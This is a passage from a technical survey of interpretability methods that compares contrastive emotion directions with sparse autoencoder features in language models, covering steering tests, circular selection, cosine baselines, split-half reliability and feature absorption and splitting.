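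The effect of steering can depend on its strength, so a test at a single strength could support the wrong label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest activations suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature did not add more disclaimers. At one strength, the model often took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared.

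### A catalogue of 27 emotions

The most extensive search for emotion features combines several of these methods. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) looked for features for the 27 emotions listed by the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner. They used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with a public SAE of 131,072 features from a layer just under halfway through the model. The Gemma SAE was trained on the chat version but the Llama SAE on the base version, which could explain some of the differences between the two models.

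Each candidate feature goes through three stages:

1. The logit lens scores the feature against a list of words for the emotion.
2. A language model, Qwen3-235B, reads the feature's 25 most promoted tokens and rates from 1 to 10 how purely they express the emotion.
3. The researchers steer with the feature while the model writes scenes, and five language models judge the emotion in each scene. A scene counts as a hit if at least three judges choose the target emotion.

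Presa and de Oliveira also steered with features picked at random, to see what the judges would make of them. The results from Llama show why no single stage is enough:

| Feature | Reason for testing it | Words it promotes | Judges' verdict after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39496 | promotes boredom words | "boring", "boredom", "bored" | boredom in 3 of 3 scenes |
| 57497 | fires most on confusion scenes | "street", "city", "sidewalk" | confusion in 0 of 7 |
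| 25003 | promotes comedy words, rated 10 | "comedy", "comedian" | embarrassment in 2 of 3 |
| 115327 | candidate for awe, rated 7 | "atmospheric", "feeling", "impact" | awe in 3 of 3 |
| 5109 | candidate for horror | the endings "-lessly" and "-fully" | horror in 7 of 7 |
| 120000 | random control | none relevant | confusion in 6 of 7 |

Ranking features by activation often found ones for the situation in a scene rather than the emotion. The feature that fired most distinctively on the boredom scenes promotes "wait", "waiting" and "patience", and the one for excitement promotes "festival", "concert" and "camping". Presa and de Oliveira at first took a feature for city streets to be the model's confusion feature. When steering with it produced scenes of city streets and no confusion, they concluded that Llama's training had suppressed confusion. A logit-lens search later found a different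 feature, which promotes "clarify" and "misconception", and the judges found confusion in all three scenes produced by steering with it.

The logit lens was also misleading in some cases. By this test, the comedy feature would have passed as an amusement feature, and there is little reason to choose the horror feature. The catalogue's sadness feature promotes mostly junk tokens, but steering with it produced sadness in all five scenes.

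Steering with feature 120000, a random control, made the text incoherent, and the judges called it "confused". That casts some doubt on the confusion feature, which needed the strongest steering of the first 12 emotions in Llama. The result also shows that the two random features Presa and de Oliveira used per test are too few to measure how often steering produces each verdict by accident. They suggest using 50. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 50 random directions and found that random steering of matched strength reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so a random control is not the same as no steering.

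### Joy, adoration and the final count

Presa and de Oliveira report a working feature for each of the first 12 emotions in both models. When the judges had to say whether a scene *primarily* expressed the emotion, 12 of the other 15 emotions had a single working feature in Llama. The best feature for disgust got only 6 of 10 votes, and no single feature worked for joy or adoration.

Combining features worked for both joy and adoration. For joy, the combination was a feature for excitement at strength 8 and one for a reverent, grateful first-person voice at strength 4.5. Five judges each voted on three scenes, and all 15 votes were for joy. Adoration combined a romance feature, the same reverent voice, and a feature that makes the model show emotions through physical detail instead of naming them. It got 12 of 15 votes. Presa and de Oliveira tried five combinations for each emotion, guided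 by their own sense of what makes up each one, so other combinations might work as well.

Such a combination would affect any comparison with a contrastive direction. Suppose Llama's contrastive direction for joy were exactly the sum that Presa and de Oliveira used, and the two features were perpendicular. The direction's cosine similarity would be 0.87 with the excitement feature and 0.49 with the reverent one. A researcher looking for the single best match would conclude that the joy direction actually represented excitement, even though the two SAE features together matched it exactly.

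Joy may not need two features, despite what the recipe suggests. In Gemma, one feature got 10 of 12 votes for joy and was also the best candidate for adoration. Presa and de Oliveira also ran a version in which each judge picked one emotion from a list of 15. In that version, they report that a single feature was enough for joy and for adoration in Llama, though elsewhere they describe adoration as needing a combination.

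The totals also depend heavily on the rules. Gemma had working features for only 3 of the 15 harder emotions under the stricter yes-or-no question, but 11 under the list of 15, after the researchers also tried more steering strengths and more kinds of feature. The paper's headline totals, 27 of 27 emotions for Llama and 23 of 27 for Gemma, come from this second approach. They don't mean that the SAEs contain that many emotion features. For example, the feature counted for disgust in Llama is associated with the standard voice of an AI assistant, and Gemma's envy feature passed because it produced words for envy, without a coherent scene.

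Each verdict also rests on little evidence, with two to seven random seeds per feature and one scene per seed. The paper's own rule for confirming a feature requires hits on at least 4 of 7 seeds, but 7 of the first 12 features in Llama had three seeds and all 12 in Gemma had two. Steering strength could also change the verdict. Llama's feature for aesthetic appreciation produced that emotion in 3 of 3 scenes at a strength of 8 and confusion in 3 of 3 at 14. Reporting the strength that works best makes the success rates higher than they would be on new scenes.

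No people checked the judges' verdicts. Agreement among the judges ranged from 0.28 to 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen3-235B was both the rater in the second stage and a judge in the third. Presa and de Oliveira calculate that five judges guessing at random among 15 emotions would agree on the target only about 0.3% of the time. But judges don't guess at random, and the random feature that scored 6 out of 7 for confusion shows how far their errors can be from that calculation.

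The catalogue is best used as a list of candidates. Its strongest entries, such as the features for embarrassment and boredom, promote words for the emotion, and steering with them also produces the emotion. Presa and de Oliveira did not compare these features with contrastive directions from the same layers, which would be a natural next step.

### When the search builds in the agreement

Ranking features by a contrast is convenient, but it nearly repeats the calculation behind the contrastive direction. If a feature is active on every passage, the offset in its formula cancels, and

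mean fᵢ(emotional) − mean fᵢ(neutral) = eᵢ · v

where eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction and v is the contrastive direction from the same text. In the earlier example, the sad passages were (4, 7) and (6, 5), the neutral ones were (1, 3) and (3, 1), and v was (3, 4). A feature with encoder direction (1, 1) and offset −3 has the value 8 on both sad passages and 1 on both neutral ones. The difference is 7, which is exactly (1, 1) · (3, 4).

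The feature with the largest difference will therefore tend to have an encoder direction with a large dot product with v. If its decoder direction is similar to its encoder direction, a high cosine with v is to be expected. The identity is only approximate when the feature is inactive on some passages. With an offset of −6, for example, the difference falls to 5. But the bias remains, because the search still favors features that respond to whatever distinguishes the two sets of text. If the sad passages mention hospitals more often, the search may select a hospital feature, which will overlap with v because v also reflects the difference in hospital mentions.

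Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* quotes a definition of it as "the use of the same data for selection and selective analysis". Double dipping invalidates a test only when the result depends on how the researcher made the selection. The result depends on it here because the selection favours features with a large eᵢ · v, and the test then measures the angle between v and the same feature's decoder direction.

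### Features that cannot overlap

A selection rule can guarantee a result. *LLM Emotions*, a project on Gemma 3 1B, looked for features for 12 emotions and concluded that the emotions were "perfectly disentangled". For each pair of emotions, it kept only the features that fired for one and never for the other, then computed the cosine between the two emotions on those features. Every cosine was exactly zero because none of the remaining features fired for both emotions.

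The filter guarantees this result, because each feature that survives it has an average activation of zero for one emotion or the other, which makes every term in the dot product zero. Suppose the average activations of four features are (5, 3, 0, 2) for happiness and (4, 0, 6, 1) for sadness, which have a cosine of 0.49. Only the second and third features fire for one emotion alone, and keeping just those leaves (3, 0) and (0, 6), which have a cosine of 0. The same procedure would also "disentangle" soup recipes from bread recipes, or two random samples of the same novel, by reducing their cosine to 0.

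Across all features, cosine similarities between emotions in the same project ranged from 0.950 to 0.990. Much of that similarity probably comes from features that fire on any story, so it is not evidence that the emotions share representations. A fair test would be to identify the features exclusive to one emotion using some of the stories, then check whether they remain exclusive on the others.

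The project had too little text for that test to be convincing. It used 24 stories, two for each emotion, so a feature for libraries could count as exclusive to calmness because one calm character visited a library. It also trained a new SAE with 2,304 features on the same stories, which contained 14,252 tokens, or about six per feature. In 400 passes through so little text, an SAE can easily learn details of individual stories. Because all the training stories were written to order for the 12 emotions, the SAE was also not independent of the emotion labels the way one trained on a broad mix of text would be.

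### Separating selection from comparison

The standard remedy is to select features on one set of text and evaluate them on another. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) does this for concepts in general. It assigns each SAE feature the concept that the feature detects best on a training set, then scores the feature for that concept on a test set. The score is the probability that the feature is more active on a random example with the concept than on a random one without it.

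The text for selecting features should differ in origin and topic from the text for computing v. If v comes from stories that a model wrote, for example, the features could be selected using social media posts that people have labelled for emotion. Splitting one collection of stories in half is not enough for comparing directions, because both halves would mention hospitals equally often and so would give almost the same direction. Both steps should compare the emotion with the same kind of text, either neutral text or text about other emotions.

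Researchers can also select features without using a contrast, by the words the features promote or their effects on the output. A high cosine with v is then evidence of agreement, but similarity on the criterion used to choose the feature is not. For example, if a researcher chose a feature because it promotes "grief" and "tears", the sadness direction would be expected to promote the same words.

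Testing the chosen feature on separate text does not show whether it stands out from chance, which is a concern with 131,072 candidates. To check this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled the labels on their text 200 times and recorded the largest activation difference for any feature after each shuffle. A real sadness feature should have a larger difference on the correctly labelled text than nearly all of these 200 values.

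## Measuring how far directions and features point the same way

Once a researcher has a contrastive direction v for sadness and an SAE from the same layer of the same model, the basic comparison takes one line. For each feature i, compute the cosine between v and the feature's decoder direction dᵢ:

cᵢ = (v · dᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖dᵢ‖)

The next step is to sort the features by cᵢ, keeping the signs. Suppose the top feature in a dictionary of 16,384 responds to grief and has a cosine of 0.35. Whether that is high depends on a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best cosine that a meaningless direction would have with any feature in the same dictionary. The ceiling is the cosine that a perfect feature would have with v, which is below 1 because v comes from a limited sample of text.

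### The floor

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, and its typical size is about 1/√d. In Gemma 2 2B, where d is 2,304, that is 0.02. But the researcher has picked the best of many cosines, and the largest of m random ones is roughly

√(2 ln m / d)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 16,384 features this gives 0.09. The number of features matters surprisingly little: a dictionary eight times as large would raise the floor by only about 10%. If the researcher had chosen the grief feature beforehand, say for the words it promotes, there would be only one cosine to consider, and anything above about 0.04 would be unusual.

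Although 0.35 is far above this floor, the floor may be too low because the formula assumes that every direction is equally likely. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and both v and the decoder directions tend to lie along those high-variance directions. If they were all spread evenly over just 100 dimensions, the formula would give a floor of 0.44, and 0.35 would fall below it.

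Two studies of emotion show that zero can be a misleading baseline for cosines. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, compared speech recordings using the internal vectors of an emotion classifier. Two unrelated recordings had a cosine of 0.713, so Kuli subtracted the mean before making comparisons. In Glover's experiment on Gemma 3 1B, the lists of feature activations for hope, joy and awe had cosines of 0.92 to 0.93 with one another. Love and betrayal had a cosine of 0.82, so the higher values aren't strong evidence of a shared positive emotion. Feature activations are never negative, so cosines between such lists can't be negative either.

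The safer course is to measure the floor with shuffled labels:

1. Randomly reassign the labels "sad" and "neutral" among the passages, within each topic, keeping each passage whole.
2. Recompute v with exactly the same recipe, including any cleaning.
3. Record the largest cosine between this v and any decoder direction.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and take the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed.

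A direction computed from shuffled labels contains no consistent emotion, but it varies in the same uneven way as the model's activations. Its similarity to the dictionary's features is therefore inflated as much as the real emotion direction's is, for reasons unrelated to emotion.

The shuffled baseline doesn't account for accidental differences between the two sets of text, because shuffling removes those too. If the sad passages mention hospitals more often, a hospital feature can easily exceed the baseline. A related problem is that some features respond to emotion in general. To check for this, the researcher can compute the grief feature's cosine with the directions for fear, anger and joy. If its cosine is 0.35 with sadness and 0.33 with fear, the feature probably reflects something that unpleasant emotions share.

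### The ceiling

To find the ceiling, split the text in two, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine r between them. This is the split-half reliability. Suppose that each half gives the true direction plus some noise, that the noise in the two halves is unrelated and equally large, and that it is perpendicular to the true direction, as random noise nearly is in thousands of dimensions. If the true direction has length 1 and the noise has squared length k, then r = 1/(1 + k). Using all the text averages the two halves, which cuts the squared noise to k/2. The cosine between the full direction and the true one is then 1/√(1 + k/2), which simplifies to

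ceiling = √(2r / (1 + r))

For r = 0.65, the ceiling is 0.89. Using only half the text lowers it to √r, or 0.81.

The figure of 0.65 comes from Kuli's study of Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli computed directions for anger, happiness, sadness and surprise from 800 recordings of each, subtracting neutral recordings. Kuli then built each direction from five speakers and compared it with the directions built from five others. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, but anger also had a cosine of 0.60 with surprise. The two happiness directions had a cosine of 0.60, and happiness had a cosine of 0.59 with surprise. Only sadness was clearly distinct, with a cosine between its two directions that was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion.

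Kuli didn't use an SAE, but the results show why matching SAE features to emotion directions would be difficult. A perfect anger feature could score about 0.89 with the full anger direction. If surprise is about as reproducible as anger, a perfect surprise feature would score about 0.82 with the anger direction. A best match of 0.80 would therefore be little evidence of which emotion the feature represented. This ambiguity would come from the direction and not necessarily from the model, because a linear classifier on the same layer could tell anger from surprise 87.5% of the time.

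How the data is split also affects the measured similarity. When Kuli used different speakers for the two directions in a comparison, the similarity between different emotions was about a third lower than when the same speakers contributed to both. For written text, the equivalent precaution is to keep each topic, and ideally each author, within one half of the data.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, did this by topic. They took 100 pairs of messages, each with one pleased and one annoyed message, and averaged the split-half cosine over 100 random divisions of the topics. Using the last token of each message, they got 0.74 to 0.87 in English, depending on the model, which implies ceilings of 0.92 to 0.96. In Yoruba they got only 0.10 to 0.40. At 0.10, even a perfect feature would be expected to score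 at most about 0.43. A classifier at the same layer still recognised the pleased messages with 62.5% accuracy, so being able to detect an emotion doesn't guarantee a stable direction for it.

A direction can be stable without representing the emotion. Without a check on message length, Said and colleagues' procedure would have chosen layer 2 of the model AfroLlama for one set of Yoruba results. The direction at that layer had a split-half cosine of 0.943, but it also had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones.

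The ceiling given by the formula can be too high or too low. It may be too high because the formula treats the feature as exactly right, whereas SAEs trained from different random starts can learn different features. If the two directions share the same noise, their measured similarity can exceed the ceiling. Said and colleagues use a version that allows for noise in both directions, and they warn that it is not a strict upper bound. When they compared original messages with the same messages translated into English and back, all 15 results exceeded it, presumably because the translations kept incidental details of the originals. Selecting an SAE feature on the same passages that produced v risks a similar inflation.

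Split-half reliability also reflects only the sampling of text, not the choice of recipe. Braun found that with 200 or more examples, repeated samples from one type of prompt gave directions with cosines above 0.99, but directions for the same behaviour from different types of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. These were behaviours of an AI assistant rather than emotions, but the same should hold for emotions. A ceiling of 0.99 would then apply to only one recipe, so the whole comparison is worth repeating with a second.

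Hollowell also tested stability by resampling the 1,200 stories for each emotion and recomputing the table of cosines between all 171 emotion vectors. Tables from different versions of Gemma 2 agreed at 0.992 to 0.996, and the small differences between them were still too large to be explained by resampling. This is good evidence that the emotions' arrangement relative to one another is stable, but it doesn't give a ceiling for any one direction, because rotating all 171 vectors together would leave the table unchanged.

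### What a middling cosine can hide

A feature can fall well short of the ceiling and still capture everything in v that affects the model's output. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) offers evidence. It computed vectors for six emotions from several sources of images and text, and found a small subspace that the vectors shared across three models. On average, each vector had a cosine of only about 0.6 with its projection onto this subspace, so more than half of its squared length lay outside.

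When the researchers added only the projection to the activations of one model, Qwen3-VL, it raised the probability of the matching emotion slightly more than the full vector did. The remainder seemed to have very little effect. An SAE feature that matched the projection perfectly would have a cosine of about 0.6 with the original vector, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the feature had missed something important.

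### Encoder or decoder?

Each feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, so it has two cosines with v. In the earlier example, the model represents "happy" as (1, 0) and "cat" as (1, 1). If happy and neutral texts mention cats equally often, their difference of means points along (1, 0). Its cosine is 1 with the happy feature's ideal decoder direction, which is also (1, 0), but only 0.71 with the ideal encoder direction, (1, −1), which is perpendicular to "cat". A researcher who used the encoder weights here would therefore underestimate the match.

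In a public SAE for layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature's encoder and decoder directions typically have a cosine of around 0.7, but for one feature labelled as sadness it is 0.48. A sadness direction that matched this feature's decoder exactly would therefore have a cosine of 0.48 with its encoder.

For steering, the decoder direction is the right one to compare with v. For reading sadness, it is better to measure both the projection onto v and the feature's activation on the same text, then correlate them. The cosine between v and the encoder direction is a poor guide to whether these two readings agree, because their agreement also depends on how the model's activations vary. Suppose that the two numbers in an activation vector vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have a cosine of −0.28, but the projections onto them have a correlation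 of 0.97.

Encoder directions are more fairly compared with the weights of a linear classifier, because both tilt away from correlated concepts. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. Such weights may be less reproducible, however. Said and colleagues found that differences of means agreed better across halves than classifier weights did in all 23 cases they could compare.

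### Breaking the direction into features

The single feature that best matches v can also miss part of it, as in the earlier example of a joy direction made up of two features. But a close fit from an unrestricted combination of features is not evidence of agreement, because 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions can normally reproduce any vector, including noise.

Fortunately, the SAE supplies its own coefficients. Any activation equals its reconstruction plus an error, ε:

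x = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + ε(x)

Average this over the emotional text, average it over the comparison text, and subtract. The offset b cancels, and the left side becomes the contrastive direction:

v = Δf₁ d₁ + Δf₂ d₂ + … + Δε

Here Δf₁ is the difference in feature 1's mean activation between the two sets of text, and Δε is the difference in the mean error. The equation is exact for any SAE and any comparison text, provided that both sides use the same tokens. If the researcher has cleaned v by projecting out some directions, they have to apply the same projection to every decoder direction and to the error.

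In the earlier example, the sad average was (5, 6), the neutral average was (2, 2) and v was (3, 4). The feature with encoder direction (1, 1), offset −6 and decoder direction (0.8, 0.6) activates at 5 on both sad passages and 0 on both neutral ones. Suppose the neutral passages are partly about cooking, and a cooking feature with decoder direction (1, 0) averages 2 on them and 1 on the sad passages. Nothing else in the dictionary changes.

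| Component | Change in mean activation | Contribution to v | Share of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness feature | +5 | (4, 3) | 96% |
| Cooking feature | −1 | (−1, 0) | −12% |
| Reconstruction error | | (0, 1) | 16% |
| Total | | (3, 4) | 100% |

A component's share is its dot product with v, divided by the squared length of v. Shares add up to 100%, but a component that points partly against v, such as the cooking feature's contribution, has a negative share.

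Ranking features by their contribution to v can give a different order from ranking them by cosine. A feature that points almost exactly along v contributes nothing if it never fires on the passages, while one with a modest cosine can account for most of v if its activation rises enough on sad text. When the two rankings disagree, the ranking by contribution is the better guide to what v contains. If many features each contribute a small share, the dictionary may have split the emotion into several features.

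The error is worth reporting separately. An SAE that reconstructs ordinary text well can still do badly on emotion, because its training rewards good reconstruction on average. Errors common to both sets of text cancel in the subtraction, so a large Δε means the dictionary is missing something specific to the contrast. A researcher can treat Δε as a direction and check whether it still detects or produces sadness.

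The decomposition holds for any contrast, including one between shuffled labels, so it is not in itself evidence that the methods agree. They would agree if the error were small and tests on other text showed that the features with the largest shares are about the emotion.

### Why not encode the direction itself?

Feeding v straight into the SAE's encoder instead of doing this averaging gives the wrong answer, even in the toy example. The sadness feature's mean activation rises by 5, but applying its encoder to v gives 3 + 4 − 6 = 1. This happens because the encoder subtracts an offset of 6 that is meant for activations, and v is a difference between activations.

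Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, identified two reasons why the shortcut fails. They studied corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, using 340 pairs of contrasting prompts and an SAE for layer 14 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They also checked other behaviours, but not emotions.

The first reason Mayne and colleagues give is that a contrastive direction is unlike the encoder's usual input. It is much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's offsets outweigh it. They demonstrated this by encoding a vector of zeros. Four of its five most active features were also among the top five for the corrigibility direction, and the top feature had similar values for both, 89.06 for the zero vector and 95.04 for the corrigibility direction.

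Making v longer doesn't solve the problem. Normal activations contain a component that is present whatever the text, and the encoder's offsets partly cancel it. On random prompts, for example, activations are strongly negative along the encoder direction of that same top feature, and an offset of 86.20 brings the result back to about zero. Subtracting one average from another removes this component from v, so the offset has nothing to cancel, whatever v's length.

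The second reason is that feature activations can't be negative, but the changes that make up v can. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. The encoder can only give these features a zero, so they appear irrelevant. They can also make other features appear relevant. For example, one feature fired strongly on the negative prompts, and its direction had a cosine of −0.82 with that of a second feature, which rarely fired on either kind. Because v pointed away from the first feature, it pointed towards the second, so the encoder activated the second as if it were part of the corrigibility direction.

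Encoding an emotion direction directly could easily produce a false match. A direction computed as sadness minus joy should include a large negative amount of any joy feature. Direct encoding would hide that feature and might promote an unrelated one that points the opposite way.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations before subtracting them, which gives the Δf values in the decomposition above. They had not yet tested this, and they note that it requires two SAE reconstructions for each pair of prompts, which adds room for error.

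### Do opposites point apart?

Contrastive directions for opposite emotions often point in roughly opposite ways. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), which computed directions for 171 emotion concepts, reports a cosine of −0.83 between "optimistic" and "upset", compared with 0.97 between "happy" and "joyful". But its method subtracts the mean across emotions, which forces some cosines to be negative.

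The choice of baseline can make the directions for opposite concepts point the same way. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, computed directions for instructions such as answering in capitals or in lowercase by subtracting the activations on a prompt without the instruction from those on the same prompt with it. The directions for capitals and lowercase had a cosine similarity above 0.5, presumably because both included the model's representation of having a formatting instruction to follow.

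The directions of SAE features for opposite concepts show no consistent relationship. In two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the decoder directions of 20 pairs of features with opposite labels had an average cosine close to that of random pairs. The feature pairs with the most negative cosines, near −0.99, generally had unrelated labels. A strongly negative cosine with a sadness direction is therefore not a reason to call a feature a joy feature, and the SAE hasn't necessarily failed if its joy and sadness features have a low cosine.

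### Reported cosines

Xie's comparison also provides the most useful set of published cosines between contrastive directions and SAE features. None of them concerns emotion.

| Concept | Model | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in lowercase | Gemma 2 9B, chat | 0.50 |
| Answering in capitals | Gemma 2 9B, chat | 0.49 |
| Answering in German | Gemma 2 9B, chat | 0.46 |
| Answering in seven other languages | Gemma 2 9B, chat | 0.30–0.52 |
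| Answering in JSON, a data format | Gemma 2 9B, chat | 0.45 |
| Obeying a length limit | Gemma 2 9B, chat | 0.10 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.35 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Gemma 2 2B, base | 0.22 |

All of these cosines exceed the random-vector floor of about 0.07 for the 9B model and 0.09 for the 2B model, though the length limit's does so only narrowly. Xie doesn't report a floor from shuffled labels or a split-half ceiling. The ceiling could be quite low for the languages, because each had fewer than 30 examples and Xie used only 30% of those to compute the direction and choose the feature. Using the same examples for both steps would tend to raise the cosines.

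Xie's other measurements suggest that a cosine of this size establishes little. The features for Thai and Vietnamese had a cosine of about 0.47 with each other, higher than the 0.35 and 0.39 between feature and direction for the two languages. Likewise, the direction for capitals was at least as close to the direction for lowercase as to the capitals feature. Similar cosines also didn't imply similar effects. The cosines between feature and direction were nearly the same for capitals and JSON, but in steering tests the capitals feature worked better than the contrastive direction, while the best JSON feature worked far worse.

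No published table of this kind appears to exist for emotions in an open model. The nearest figure is a cosine of about 0.13 from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model.

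## Testing whether one emotion has been split into several features

The best cosine can be low even when the two methods agree, because the dictionary may have divided an emotion among several features that each match only part of the contrastive direction.

### How low a perfect match can go

Suppose a contrastive direction is the equal sum of k features' decoder directions, each of length 1, and every pair of features has the same cosine p. The dot product of the sum with any one feature is 1 + (k − 1)p, and the squared length of the sum is k times that. The direction's cosine with each feature is therefore

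√((1 + (k − 1)p) / k)

| Number of features | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

With nine perpendicular features, the best-matching feature has a cosine of only 0.33 with the direction, even though the nine together reconstruct it exactly. If the nine have cosines of 0.3 with one another, the best match rises to 0.61. If the weights are unequal, the heaviest feature matches better than the table shows and the others match worse.

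The same dilution affects any method that scores features one at a time. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores features using only the model's weights, and suggests splitting as one reason fewer features passed its thresholds in Llama 3.1 8B.

A cosine of 0.33 with a sadness direction doesn't by itself show that a feature is one part of a split emotion. A feature for hospitals could have the same cosine without belonging to a group that together matches the direction. The researcher has to find the rest of the group and measure how well the whole group matches. Larger groups also match better by chance. In Gemma 2 2B, the nine features closest to a random direction, out of 16,384, would together have a cosine of about 0.2 with it, and the closest 100 would reach about 0.5. Here too, shuffled labels give a safer baseline than random directions, provided that the researcher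 selects a group of the same size after each shuffle.

### Why sparsity favours narrow features

SAE training penalises feature activity, so it favours a dictionary that describes a text with one feature instead of two. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed how this affects concepts that form a hierarchy, such as sadness and grief, where grief is always a kind of sadness.

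Suppose a model represents ordinary sadness as (1, 0) and grief as (1, 1), which is the same sadness plus something specific to grief. A natural dictionary would have one feature for sadness, with decoder direction (1, 0), and another for what is specific to grief, with decoder direction (0, 1). Both features have the value 1 on a grief passage, so the sparsity penalty is 2.

If the second decoder direction changes to (0.71, 0.71) and that feature takes the value 1.41 on grief passages, it reproduces (1, 1) by itself, so the sadness feature can be zero. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. In a TopK SAE, the change frees one of the K places. The result is feature absorption, in which the sadness feature activates on every kind of sadness except grief.

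Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on four known, perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) restates the result as a continuous range of dictionaries, from the natural one to the absorbing one, that all give the same reconstruction.

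Absorption can make a contrastive direction match the wrong feature. If half of the sad passages are about grief and the neutral text averages (0, 0), the contrastive direction is (1, 0.5). Its cosine similarity is 0.89 with the sadness feature and 0.95 with the grief feature. The grief feature is the closer match whenever grief makes up more than about 41% of the sad passages.

Feature splitting removes the general feature altogether. If every sad passage concerns either grief, (1, 1, 0), or loneliness, (1, 0, 1), one feature for each is enough, and a general sadness feature would only add to the penalty. Both features contain the sadness component, so their cosine is 0.5. Features split from one emotion should therefore tend to have clearly positive cosines with each other. If nine candidates were all perpendicular to one another, they would more likely be nine separate concepts that often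 occur in sad text.

### What absorption looks like in a real model

The clearest evidence from language models comes from spelling, which Chanin and colleagues chose because the correct answer is always clear. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and its maximum is 1), but it did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature before ablating it, the effect disappeared.

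The absorbing feature had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction of a linear classifier for words starting with S, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. It fired about five times as strongly, which offset its lower cosine. A search for high cosines would probably miss the equivalent feature for sadness. Ranking features by their contribution to the contrastive direction would be more likely to find it.

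Absorption can also make a feature's encoder and decoder directions differ. In the example above, the sadness feature needs an encoder direction like (1, −1) to stay inactive on grief, while its decoder direction is still (1, 0). Chanin and colleagues suggest using such mismatches to look for absorption, though mismatches can have other causes.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that, besides split features, larger dictionaries contain features for information that smaller ones missed. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of these new features at only about a third when the dictionary doubles in size.

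A narrow dictionary is not a neutral reference either. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, narrow dictionaries have a complementary error, and SAEs that allow too few active features can mix correlated concepts. A single broad feature for sadness might therefore blend sadness, illness and death.

### Four tests for a split

Suppose a researcher has found nine features that seem related to sadness. They could be parts of one emotion, near-copies of one feature, features for related emotions, or noise. No single test separates all four possibilities, but together these should:

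| Test | Split | Duplicates | Related emotions | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the features fire on different sad passages? | Yes | No | Often | No clear pattern |
| Does steering with each one produce sadness? | Yes | Yes | No, each produces its own emotion | No |
| Do they jointly rebuild the direction on new text? | Yes, much better than one alone | Hardly better than one alone | Partly | No |
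| Do they merge in a narrower dictionary? | Yes | Yes | Not usually | No |

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a broad feature as split when narrow features together cover its cases and hardly overlap. To test this for sadness, the researcher can count how many sad passages activate at least one of the narrow features and how many activate several.

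Chanin and colleagues use a related test. They train a linear classifier on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as a split. In one dictionary, they found two features for words starting with L, one for lowercase "l" and one for uppercase "L". A duplicate feature would add almost nothing to the classifier. But this test isn't enough by itself, because a hospital feature could improve a sadness classifier without representing any part of sadness.

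**Each feature should produce the same emotion when steered.** The hospital feature fails this test if steering with it produces mentions of hospitals without sadness. Steering also distinguishes a split from a combination, such as joy in Llama, where neither an excitement feature nor a reverent voice was enough alone. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) found that steering with three or six features instead of one helped anger and sadness in synthetic speech more than happiness. Those emotions may have been split, or each feature may control a different part of, for example, a sad voice, such as its pitch or pace. The top six features for each emotion did not overlap with those for the others, but the study chose them for their selectivity, which makes overlap unlikely.

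To test whether a group of features rebuilds the contrastive direction, the researcher chooses the features on one half of the text, adds up their contributions there, and takes the cosine between this sum and the contrastive direction from the other half. If the split-half reliability is r, a perfect group should have a cosine of about √r. The researcher then compares the group's cosine with those of the best single feature and of groups chosen after shuffling the labels.

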